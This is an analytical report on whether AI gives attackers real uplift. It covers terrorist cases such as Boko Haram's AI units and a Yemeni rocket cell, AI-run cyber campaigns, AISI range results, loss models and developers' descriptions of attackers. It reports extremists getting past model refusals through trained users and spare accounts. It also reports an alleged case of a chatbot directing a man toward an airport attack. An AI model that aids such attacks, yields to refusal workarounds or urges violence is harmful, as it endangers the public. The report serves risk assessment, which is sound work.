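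The 16-year-old attacker in Pirkkala relied on a chatbot for much longer and used a much simpler weapon. He spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with it before stabbing three female classmates. Stabbing people he saw at school took little technical knowledge, so his long use of the chatbot is not good evidence that he needed its advice. Attackers can use AI heavily and gain almost no capability. The same is true of Tira, where a teenager consulted ChatGPT before entering a police station with a blade and trying to stab an officer.

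In May 2025, a man who had consulted an AI chat program bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) groups the bombing with the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Tira cases. US prosecutors alleged that another man had sent the bomber chemicals. If so, AI may have supplied some of the explanation while a person supplied the materials, as one would expect, since a chatbot can't provide them.

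Foiled plots are even weaker evidence of whether attackers depend on AI. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports the arrest of a 27-year-old Tunisian man in May 2026. He allegedly planned to attack a Jewish site or a museum in Paris, and investigators say he used AI in his planning. Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked, with or without AI.

Most of the recorded use is fairly ordinary. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found plotters using AI to learn about a subject, visualise a plan and refine it. Students and office workers use it in the same ways. In September 2025, an article for GNET concluded that no public case showed generative AI giving an attacker capabilities that would have been hard to get elsewhere. It added that at least two of the three main cases it discussed might not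 count as terrorism.

### Chatbots and the wish to attack

The judgements above are about skill, but a chatbot could also affect whether someone attacks at all, and for a few people this may be the larger effect. In December 2021 Jaswant Chail, who believed that his chatbot was a loving girlfriend, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. ICCT uses his case to discuss the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human qualities such as empathy to a computer program. ICCT considers it more likely that chatbots will unintentionally speed up a vulnerable person's radicalisation than that extremists will use AI propaganda to do so.

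In a lawsuit over the death of a man named Gavalas, his family alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot directed him to attack Miami International Airport. The New Republic reports that he attempted a mass-casualty attack there and took his own life directly afterward. He had first used Gemini for travel planning and help with writing. According to the article, no recruiter or extremist forum was involved.

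If the allegation is true, the case fits the ladder poorly. Gavalas would be on the lowest step because no other person was involved, but the chatbot's role would have been close to a remote coach's. The case would also be the clearest example of an attack that depended on AI, since there would have been no attempt without the chatbot. He may not have gained any skill from it, however. In the four-factor model of expected harm, a chatbot that leads people to attack raises the number of attackers and can leave their chance of success unchanged, so a test of technical uplift would miss the added harm.

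The allegation has not yet been proved. A chatbot's influence on someone is also hard to separate from the distress that led him to spend so much time with it. Schuurman and colleagues found that lone actors' ties to other people sustained their motives, but no comparable study has followed people whose main tie was to a chatbot.

### The Red Fort cell

The cell linked to the Red Fort bombing already had some specialisation when it used AI. In November 2025 a car bomb exploded near the fort, killing at least a dozen people and injuring more than 20. Tech Against Terrorism's report, as quoted by The National, links the plot to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell whose "in-house engineer" had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. The report describes the case as an early, lethal example of AI used as an operational assistant.

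The cell had assigned the technical work to one person, who could study full-time and could probably judge answers better than the others. AI may have made him faster or filled gaps in what he knew, but the cell evidently still needed him. He also used YouTube videos, so it is hard to isolate what ChatGPT contributed.

It is unclear whether the cell belongs on the fourth or fifth step. Its alignment with al-Qaeda shows a shared cause, but does not by itself show that anyone outside the cell chose the target, time or method.

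### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an organisation using AI comes from Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of the jihadist movement Boko Haram. The movement has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and a group usually known as JAS. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria.

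They described both factions using AI before, during and after attacks. Members asked it to identify captured military equipment, help with faulty weapons and improve explosive devices. Some sought tactical advice during an operation, and others used it afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Juelich adds in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, that former members said AI played an important role in learning to arm drones.

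Both factions set up dedicated units for this work. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. According to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, the factions staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions, trained commanders, and turned the models' answers into advice for the chain of command.

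Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a model and sent back an answer. This must have been slower than giving every fighter a chatbot, but it let someone with relevant experience read the answer before anyone acted on it. The factions may have had other reasons, such as secrecy or protecting commanders' authority, but the arrangement fits the argument that an organisation can give a model to the member best able to catch its errors.

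A unit can also survive the loss of a member. If one trained member of a ten-person unit is killed or defects, the unit still has nine people and its devices and accounts. When police arrest a lone attacker, he can no longer use his AI skills to carry out the attack.

The units also had an advantage in dealing with safeguards. Former members said that models sometimes refused their requests, but that trained users could often get past the refusals or ask outside trainers for help. Banning one account did not stop them because they had others. Tech Against Terrorism's single-question benchmark represents these users poorly. The GAO's persistent investigators are a closer match, but they had no network of trainers.

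### How the skill reached Nigeria

Outside jihadist contacts brought much of this skill to the two factions. Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. One reported session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers "assembled the top people in a room" and used a projector, a former member said in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

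Trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders to use the models and offered help afterwards. ASIS International says this support lasted several years and included paid subscriptions. Members of JAS said they had also received training, through different contacts.

ISWAP therefore gained a skill through a loose international tie. The visitors did not have to command its attacks for their instruction to be useful. Once they had trained a few senior people, the faction's own hierarchy could spread and control the knowledge. Juelich suggests that AI skills are spreading between armed groups through the channels they already used to share weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics.

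Juelich thinks other Islamic State affiliates have probably had similar training, because the organisation shares technical skills across its provinces. But this is an inference, as her interviews cover only Nigeria.

Visiting trainers in this network could watch a commander make a mistake and correct it, whereas an online guide gives every reader the same instructions. Using a chatbot is much easier than building the laser that Collins studied, but the Islamic State's operatives evidently still thought it worth travelling to teach in person.

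### How far the interviews can be trusted

Juelich had good access to people who rarely talk to researchers. She had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her on the trust the interviews required. Members of two rival factions described similar arrangements, which makes it less likely that one group invented them. The interviewees also mentioned refusals and other difficulties, so they did not present AI as easy to use.

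The sample is still small, at 57 interviews with 27 people, or about two each. A second interview can show whether someone's story stays the same, but it does not add another witness. Several interviewees may also have attended the same training or heard the same stories in camp. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who would have seen more of the AI units than ordinary fighters did.

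They were also reporting their own side's successes. One said that bombs became more powerful after members consulted AI, but nobody measured their power before and after. Another recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said that AI had helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. Losing 30% of a force is a strong reason to try smaller units, so commanders might have reached the same conclusion without a chatbot.

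A foreign trainer who comes to a camp to teach AI may also answer questions about weapons or tactics from his own experience. If results then improve, former members might credit AI for what they learned from the trainer. eNCA also mentions the internet and foreign and local expertise, both of which belong in the baseline.

According to HSToday, Juelich did not measure the size of Boko Haram's gains from AI, and she does not claim that the group needed AI to carry out any of its attacks. She describes the gains as incremental and warns that they can build up. The study is strong evidence that Boko Haram adopted AI and organised itself to use it, but weaker evidence about how much the group gained from it.

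Sources disagree on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mainly to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Juelich's own article, the better authority, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. Former members said the use of AI began in 2023 and the foreign training took place between 2023 and 2025.

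The models of those years were much weaker than today's. RAND's trial with a model from summer 2023 found no significant improvement in plans for biological attacks, yet former Boko Haram members reported practical help from tools the group began using that year. These findings are compatible because the fighters asked about conventional weapons and tactics, which are easier subjects, and could try out the advice repeatedly. Current models could help them more, but companies have changed their safeguards since then, and Juelich did not test whether the same users could get past the current ones.

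### The weapons cell in Yemen

A coding agent can do work that a chatbot can only advise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including work on conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes one case from the report, in which a cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of software engineers. The cell was developing a guided rocket and two types of missile, and it test-fired the rocket.

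Juelich attributes this work to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The programme's location and scale make that plausible, but according to The Next Web, Anthropic described the group only as a cell in the north.

According to Anthropic, AI replaced members of the project, but the organisation around them still had to supply a rocket, a place to launch it and people who could learn from the test. One of the missile programmes had a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km. An isolated person with the same coding agent could perhaps produce similar software, but would have no rocket to install it in.

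Unlike Juelich's interviews, Anthropic's evidence doesn't depend on memory, because the company can see what users asked its model to do. But it sees only its own service and may not know how well the cell would have done with another model or a hired programmer. It also chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse.

### Use without uplift

None of these records compares plotters who used AI with similar plotters who did not, which is necessary to measure uplift. Suppose 100 people plot attacks in a year, 40 of them use a chatbot, and the chatbot has no effect on whether they carry out an attack. If 30% of each group completes an attack, the chatbot users carry out 12 attacks and the others carry out 18. A list of AI cases would include those 12 attacks, although AI caused none of them.

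If 80 of the next year's 100 plotters use a chatbot and the success rate stays at 30%, the list of attacks with recorded AI use doubles to 24, while the total number of attacks remains 30. The concentration of ICCT's cases since 2025 might have a similar explanation, since many more people now use chatbots for all kinds of tasks. It might also reflect a real increase in capability, or better searches of suspects' devices. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

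Chat logs also make AI use easier for investigators to find than many other sources of help, and give journalists a good reason to report it. A log may preserve each question with its date, while talking to a friend or reading a book leaves no such record. When someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider holds a record, so known cases are probably weighted towards hosted models.

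Counting foiled plots can overstate the danger, because some suspects would never have carried out the attack they discussed, but it can also understate it, because some plots never become public. AI use can itself lead police to a plot, as when a provider refers a user to them. ICCT's 12 incidents, half of which were completed attacks, are not enough to estimate how often plotters who use AI succeed. They are not a random sample, and even if they were, six successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

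Researchers could get closer to causation with records of attacks by trained and untrained groups:

effect of training = change in the trained group − change in the untrained group

Suppose the share of bombs that work rises from 50% to 65% in a group that received AI training, and from 50% to 60% in a similar group that did not. The trained group improved by 15 percentage points, but only 5 can be due to the training, because the other group improved by 10 without it. Even those 5 might come from other things the trainers taught, or from a decision to train the groups that were already improving fastest.

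Such a comparison would be difficult for Boko Haram because both factions received training. Researchers might be able to make it with other Islamic State affiliates if they could establish which had training and when. It would still be a better test than asking former members how much AI helped them.

### Individuals and organisations

The cases so far offer little support for Hall's expectation that AI would matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. The lone attackers mostly used chatbots as a convenient source of information, and several chose weapons that took little skill. Boko Haram integrated AI more fully than any other group or attacker on record. It had specialists to check answers, money for subscriptions and fighters to carry out the advice. It could also review a failed attack with AI and try again, which a lone attacker can rarely do.

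This pattern is what one would expect if AI complemented organisation, but it does not show that organised groups gain more. A faction with a whole AI unit might improve only slightly, while a lone attacker might improve a great deal from one good answer. Organised use would also look more elaborate even if both gained equally, because police publish a lone attacker's questions, whereas Juelich's interviewees could describe training, staffing and access.

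How much AI helps also depends on the type of attack. Nearly all these cases involve physical violence, where advice is of limited use without weapons, materials and practice. Anthropic's Yemen case suggests that AI can replace skilled people in software work, although the group in that case already had the hardware.

A single movement can contain both kinds of user. Broekaert and Clarke note that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised, with regional affiliates as well as people who attack in their name without belonging to them. They expect such movements to benefit especially from anything that makes planning easier. ISWAP's commanders got trainers and equipment, while most people inspired by the Islamic State have to work out how to use a chatbot for themselves. That could change if the trainers began to coach individuals online, since much of their follow-up help can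 be given to people outside a camp.

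## Cyberattacks by single operators and small crews

AI is most likely to replace members of a group in cyberattacks, because an agent can carry out most of the steps itself and the attacker needs no materials or manual skill. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that AI companies have a commercial reason to build the ability these attacks require, since paying customers want models that write and understand code, and a model that understands code can find flaws in it. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled labour has been the main limit on cyberattacks until now, because there are far more vulnerable companies than people trained to attack them.

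Failed attempts are also cheaper. Police often arrest a bomber whose device fails, but someone who can't get into one company's network can try another the same day. Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of success, and that each failure has a chance q of ending the campaign, for instance through arrest. Then

chance of success within n attempts = p × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), where r = (1 − p)(1 − q)

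If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failures have no consequences, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and an 87% chance in 40. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of ending the campaign, the chance of success is 21% whether the attacker plans 20 attempts or 40. An agent that doubles the number of attempts is therefore very useful only to an attacker who can fail safely. Murphy and Stone note that investigators have identified many attackers by their human habits, such as how they design and reuse tools. An agent that writes the tools might leave fewer of these traces.

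### AISI's simulated company network

AISI compared open-weight and closed models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack, from initial scouting to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

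Small improvements on single steps can turn a model that usually fails at a long attack into one that usually succeeds. If every step were equally difficult, a 30% chance of completing all 32 steps would correspond to a 96.3% chance at each one. A model that managed 98.4% at each step would complete the chain 60% of the time.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, Tech Jack Solutions reported 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but said it had not checked these figures against AISI's own publication. Even if the figures are right, a rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts could easily be chance. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, and by July it had reached 28.5 for the best American models.

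A second range simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, when it got stuck in the office part of the network. By May it had completed both ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Neither result shows that a model could break into a well-defended company. The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks much of the security software that real networks run. Setting off alerts also has no consequences there, so a model can try things that would get an intruder on a real network locked out. AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had got it inside.

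Money may partly make up for a lack of staff. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker who could pay for a longer run might get further. AISI estimates that a long attempt with a hosted model costs about $85, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time.

The ranges test models working alone, while RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested people with and without AI on hacking challenges. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and participants with technical backgrounds 1.4 times faster. This suggests that AI helps beginners more, but the result was not statistically significant. It also covers only people who finished, so it would understate AI's benefit if AI enabled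 some weak novices to finish slowly instead of giving up. Refusals slowed some participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up questions.

### One operator with many victims

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The company said the agent helped at every stage, from finding targets to writing the ransom demands. A team would normally have divided up this work.

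People working alone or in pairs committed extortion and fraud long before coding agents existed. Murray and colleagues list cases from before ChatGPT in which a man posing as a construction company's employee redirected $470,000 in payments, a couple in California redirected $2.8 million, and another attacker blackmailed patients of the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo with their stolen records. The fact that an extortionist worked alone therefore isn't evidence that AI made him more capable. Anthropic's case stands out for the number of organisations the extortionist attacked in one campaign, which suggests that AI mainly increased the number of attacks he attempted. The count of victims doesn't show how many other intrusions failed, or how many he could have managed with ordinary tools.

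The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 involved a much stronger attacker, which the company identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The model's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results.

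Both attackers had the same kind of agent do much of the work, but they started with different resources. The extortionist apparently used it in place of colleagues. The state-linked group already had skilled people who could build a system around the agent, choose targets of intelligence value and use whatever they stole. AI can therefore substitute for an organisation or add to what an existing one can do. Neither case has a baseline, so it is unclear which attacker gained more.

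A larger set of records suggests that these operations differ from ordinary misuse in how they combine steps. Anthropic later matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Every observation fitted an existing category. But the catalogue had no entries for the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart, such as letting AI run a whole sequence of steps or change course without a person, so an analyst who counted only methods could miss this difference. The observations come from one company's customers, and a single operation can produce many of them.

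### What small crews can already buy

Cybercriminals can buy many of the things an organisation would provide. Brokers break into networks and sell the access. Ransomware operators write software that locks a victim's files and lend it to the crews who carry out the attacks, known as affiliates, in return for about 20% of the ransom. These people are loosely connected, since a broker usually has no say in what a buyer does with the access. A lone cybercriminal can already buy these services, so AI has to be cheaper or better to add much.

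A language model can write ransomware code, but it can't supply the trust and reputation that parts of the ransomware business depend on. One view among the experts Murray and colleagues consulted was that getting accepted is the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate, harder than the technical work. The LockBit group asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. An independent crew could use older, freely available ransomware, but victims are more likely to pay a group whose name they recognise as a credible threat. Other experts thought that newcomers could manage without an affiliation, especially in countries with weak law enforcement.

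### A model of expected losses

Murray and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tries to quantify these effects. It models nine combinations of attacker, target and method, covering RAND's five tiers from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). It leaves out combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, which limits what the model can show about small attackers. If a kind of attack never happens without AI, its baseline is zero, and the method has no good way to estimate how often AI would make it happen.

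For each scenario they estimated the four factors of expected harm without AI. The example they set out in full is ransomware against small firms by OC3 crews of about ten people:

10 crews × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the crew's chances of success at each technical step, all of which are at least 50%. The damage figure is an average ransom of $165,000, which allows for the 70% of victims who do not pay, plus $650,000 in recovery costs.

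Murray and colleagues then linked these factors to two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess and a range, discussed the differences with the others and then estimated again. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an account by SaferAI, which led the work, says that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, so the team used language models instead of experts for the other eight.

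In the last step, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together. It does this many thousands of times to produce a range of possible losses. The table shows the direction of change for AI systems of late 2025, compared with no AI.

| Tier | Scenario | Expected losses | Main reason or detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Invoice fraud by email | Up, the largest rise of the nine | More convincing personal messages and many more attacks |
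| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Up | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords for sale | Up | Better chance of success |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Up | Better chance of success |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Up | More attackers and many more successful attacks |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Down | Little change in the number of attackers, lower estimated ransoms |
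| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Up | Better chance of success |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Up | Little help yet with the most sophisticated steps |
| OC5 | Espionage | Down | All four factors fell |

The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder capable attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's and excluded some of the very large losses, which lowers the average even if the attack itself hasn't changed.

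For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million a year with late-2025 AI, and 90% of the results lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With a model able to solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total was $196 million, with a 90% range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure is not directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline multiplies single best estimates, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated ones did.

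Murray and colleagues also compared attacks on small and large targets. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of crews attacking small firms and the number of successful attacks on them, but changed both numbers much less for large firms. In the infrastructure scenarios, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities, while the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones. Successful attacks therefore rose more for small targets in both comparisons, but the model doesn't show that attackers will lose interest in large ones.

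AI can also change where attacks tend to fail. According to SaferAI, crews attacking small firms without AI failed more often at gaining extra permissions than at moving from one machine to another. With late-2025 AI, the order reversed. A defence that strengthened only the step where attackers used to fail more often could therefore become less effective as models improve.

SaferAI had not checked the model against real incidents when it published this account, and the model assumes that defences stay the same. A reader also objected that experts might do better estimating total losses directly, because the number of attacks could jump once an attack becomes profitable, and a chain of separate estimates might miss that.

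### Infrastructure and incentives

Criminals may not use a model even if it performs well on a hacking test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment also has to estimate how often attackers will adopt a capability and how much damage it would do. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid existing defences.

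Models could write fluent phishing emails by the end of 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A separate industry count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell sharply. The group that keeps the count attributed the fall to the closure of a service that offered free web addresses. If that is right, access to cheap infrastructure had limited phishing more than the ability to write emails. Some fraudsters may not want better emails. Cormac Herley has argued that they make messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

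The absence of a surge in phishing is hard to reconcile with the risk model, whose largest estimated increase is for an email fraud that relies on personalised messages. Both findings could be true, because invoice fraud aimed at one company needs more careful writing than mass phishing, and better messages could raise losses without raising the number of reports. The phishing data also end early, and Adam Swanda, an author of both papers, and Lukošiūtė accept that adoption may be gradual. But the email fraud estimates came from simulated experts, so the absence of a surge is a good reason to treat them cautiously.

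Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested chat assistants with 100 realistic technical questions an attacker might ask. The models complied with most of them, but their answers were only moderately accurate, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the overall risk moderate. Because the test covered questions and answers rather than agents, it is weaker evidence about an operator like the extortionist Anthropic described, whose agent could run a program, detect that it had failed and try again.

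### Organisations that are slow to patch

Defenders can use the same models. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that the ability to find a weakness helps an attacker exploit it and a defender fix it. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it fixed before release. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for faulty settings, and fixed several real problems.

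Whether this favours attackers or defenders depends on how much work each side does. Murphy and Stone discuss an analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra effort on both sides helps attackers when overall effort is low and defenders when it is high. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, the attacker finds a share a of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes a share b. The attacker can then use

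20 × a × (1 − b)

flaws on average.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 16.2 |

If both sides improve together, the attacker gains at first and then loses the advantage. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who runs it first. The last row describes a defender who doesn't keep up. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed.

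Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are in this position, and call them trailing-edge organisations. These firms have old software, too few security staff and little urgency about installing updates that fix known flaws. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. AI may find flaws for these companies faster than they can deal with them. It will also help attackers exploit known flaws sooner, so a company that reached today's best practice could still be too slow.

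Such companies have often been safe because attacking them was unprofitable. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of earning $20,000, and so is worth $400 on average. It would lose money if it took 20 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour, or $1,000, but it would be profitable if an agent could make the attempt for $85. This example ignores the cost of infrastructure and of collecting the money, the obstacles that Lukošiūtė and Swanda emphasise, but it shows how cheaper labour could expose organisations that attackers used to ignore. CSIS's *Who Pays?* likewise expects some organisations to bear more of the costs of AI-enabled attacks than others, because their resources for security differ so much.

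A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself, so its operator doesn't have to choose each victim. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports experts' estimates of the damage worms would cause if AI able to help create them became widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which restrictions on AI models would best reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues' method also works least well for rare losses of this size, because it relies on experts' estimates of averages and people find extreme outcomes hard to estimate.

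## Assigning capability in threat models

To estimate losses from cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues first had to make assumptions about the attackers and their resources. Such assumptions are part of a threat model, an explicit account that also covers the steps attackers might follow and the effects. AI developers need threat models too, because a safeguard that stops a lone novice may not stop a team of specialists. Many developers describe the attackers they worry about in frontier safety policies, which set out the safeguards a company will apply once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability.

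### How developers describe attackers

Developers were grading attackers by skill and resources before these policies existed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, included a short analysis of possible misuse. It distinguished attackers with low or moderate skill and resources from highly skilled, well-resourced groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored groups. It did not distinguish lone attackers from small cells.

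Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of 21 April 2026. The table summarises six of them, with Anthropic's updated to July.

| Developer | Date of policy | Attackers with chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
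| Anthropic | July 2026 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | None described |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Meta | April 2026 | Small cells with low or moderate skill, up to well-resourced groups with high skill | None described, though the policy mentions work that takes expert teams a month or more |
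| Microsoft | February 2025 | People with a scientific or technical education, up to experts with PhDs | Low-skilled actors, up to well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Novices with a basic technical background, experts and terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |

Most of these descriptions grade education, skill or resources. Few mention group size, and none covers outside help. Meta refers to "small cells". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong case that their models would not greatly raise the risk of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". Neither phrase gives a number, so a tester could reasonably study pairs or teams of ten.

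Words such as "well-resourced" are just as hard to apply. In April, Anthropic's policy gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of attackers who might develop novel weapons. The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July refers instead to a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy. The new wording is specific enough to dispute, but the April wording quoted by Zhang gave no amount of money, so it is unclear whether Anthropic now has a richer attacker in mind or has only relabelled the same one.

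OpenAI's descriptions may also change soon. They come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The most concrete description of an attacker in Zhang's survey came from Magic, a smaller developer. In 2024 it considered a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. Zhang argues that such a description gives testers something to match their test against. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Major developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions either, although they cannot withdraw a released model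 if they misjudge who will use it.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is unusual because it defines the danger as AI replacing a member of a team. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team can use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. The policy suggests comparing this with, for example, a world where the best available AI models date from 2023. This fixed baseline would capture gains that build up over several models. But the threshold concerns a team that already has money and trained scientists, so it does not cover AI taking the place of a whole organisation.

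### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang made his survey for a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, submitted in June 2026. In it he proposes that all developers describe attackers by the same six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

- Technical sophistication is the ability to use, run and alter AI models.
- Prior domain knowledge is expertise in the relevant subject, apart from anything AI can supply.
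- Organisational capacity is the structure of the group the attacker works in.
- Operational infrastructure is the equipment and facilities the attacker already has.
- Financial capacity runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- Time horizon runs from less than a day to more than six months.

Where he could, Zhang used records of real attacks to set the boundaries between tiers. For example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fall into his two lowest financial tiers, which together cover costs up to $50,000 in 2026 prices. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices and fall into the third tier.

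The organisational tiers combine Kilberg's structures for terrorist groups with Pantucci's types of lone attacker. Each tier adds one feature to the previous one.

| Tier | People | Feature added |
|---|---|---|
| Siloed | One, or a cluster of two to four | – |
| Group | About 4 to 12 | Informal leadership |
| Specialised | 12 to 30 | Defined roles |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command |
| Institutional | 100 or more | Knowledge that does not depend on particular members |

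The taxonomy is most useful for checking whether a test fits the attacker it is supposed to represent. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had eight weeks, which is in the fourth of the five time tiers, and a fully equipped laboratory, which is in at least the second infrastructure tier. A novice with only household equipment is in the lowest infrastructure tier, so the trial doesn't represent him well even if he has the same knowledge and time. The GAO's investigators got usable plans from chatbots in less than 12 hours, which is in the shortest time tier. Zhang cites data on 272 American terrorism cases in which only about 5% of attackers planned for less than a day, so most plotters would have longer to question a chatbot.

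Zhang gives two examples of complete profiles. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, has little money and can use a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five with more money and technical skill but little knowledge of its target. The two need different tests, even though both could be called "moderately capable". Because the student already knows the subject, Zhang would test whether a model helps with planning. For the criminal group, Zhang would test whether a model speeds up research on the target.

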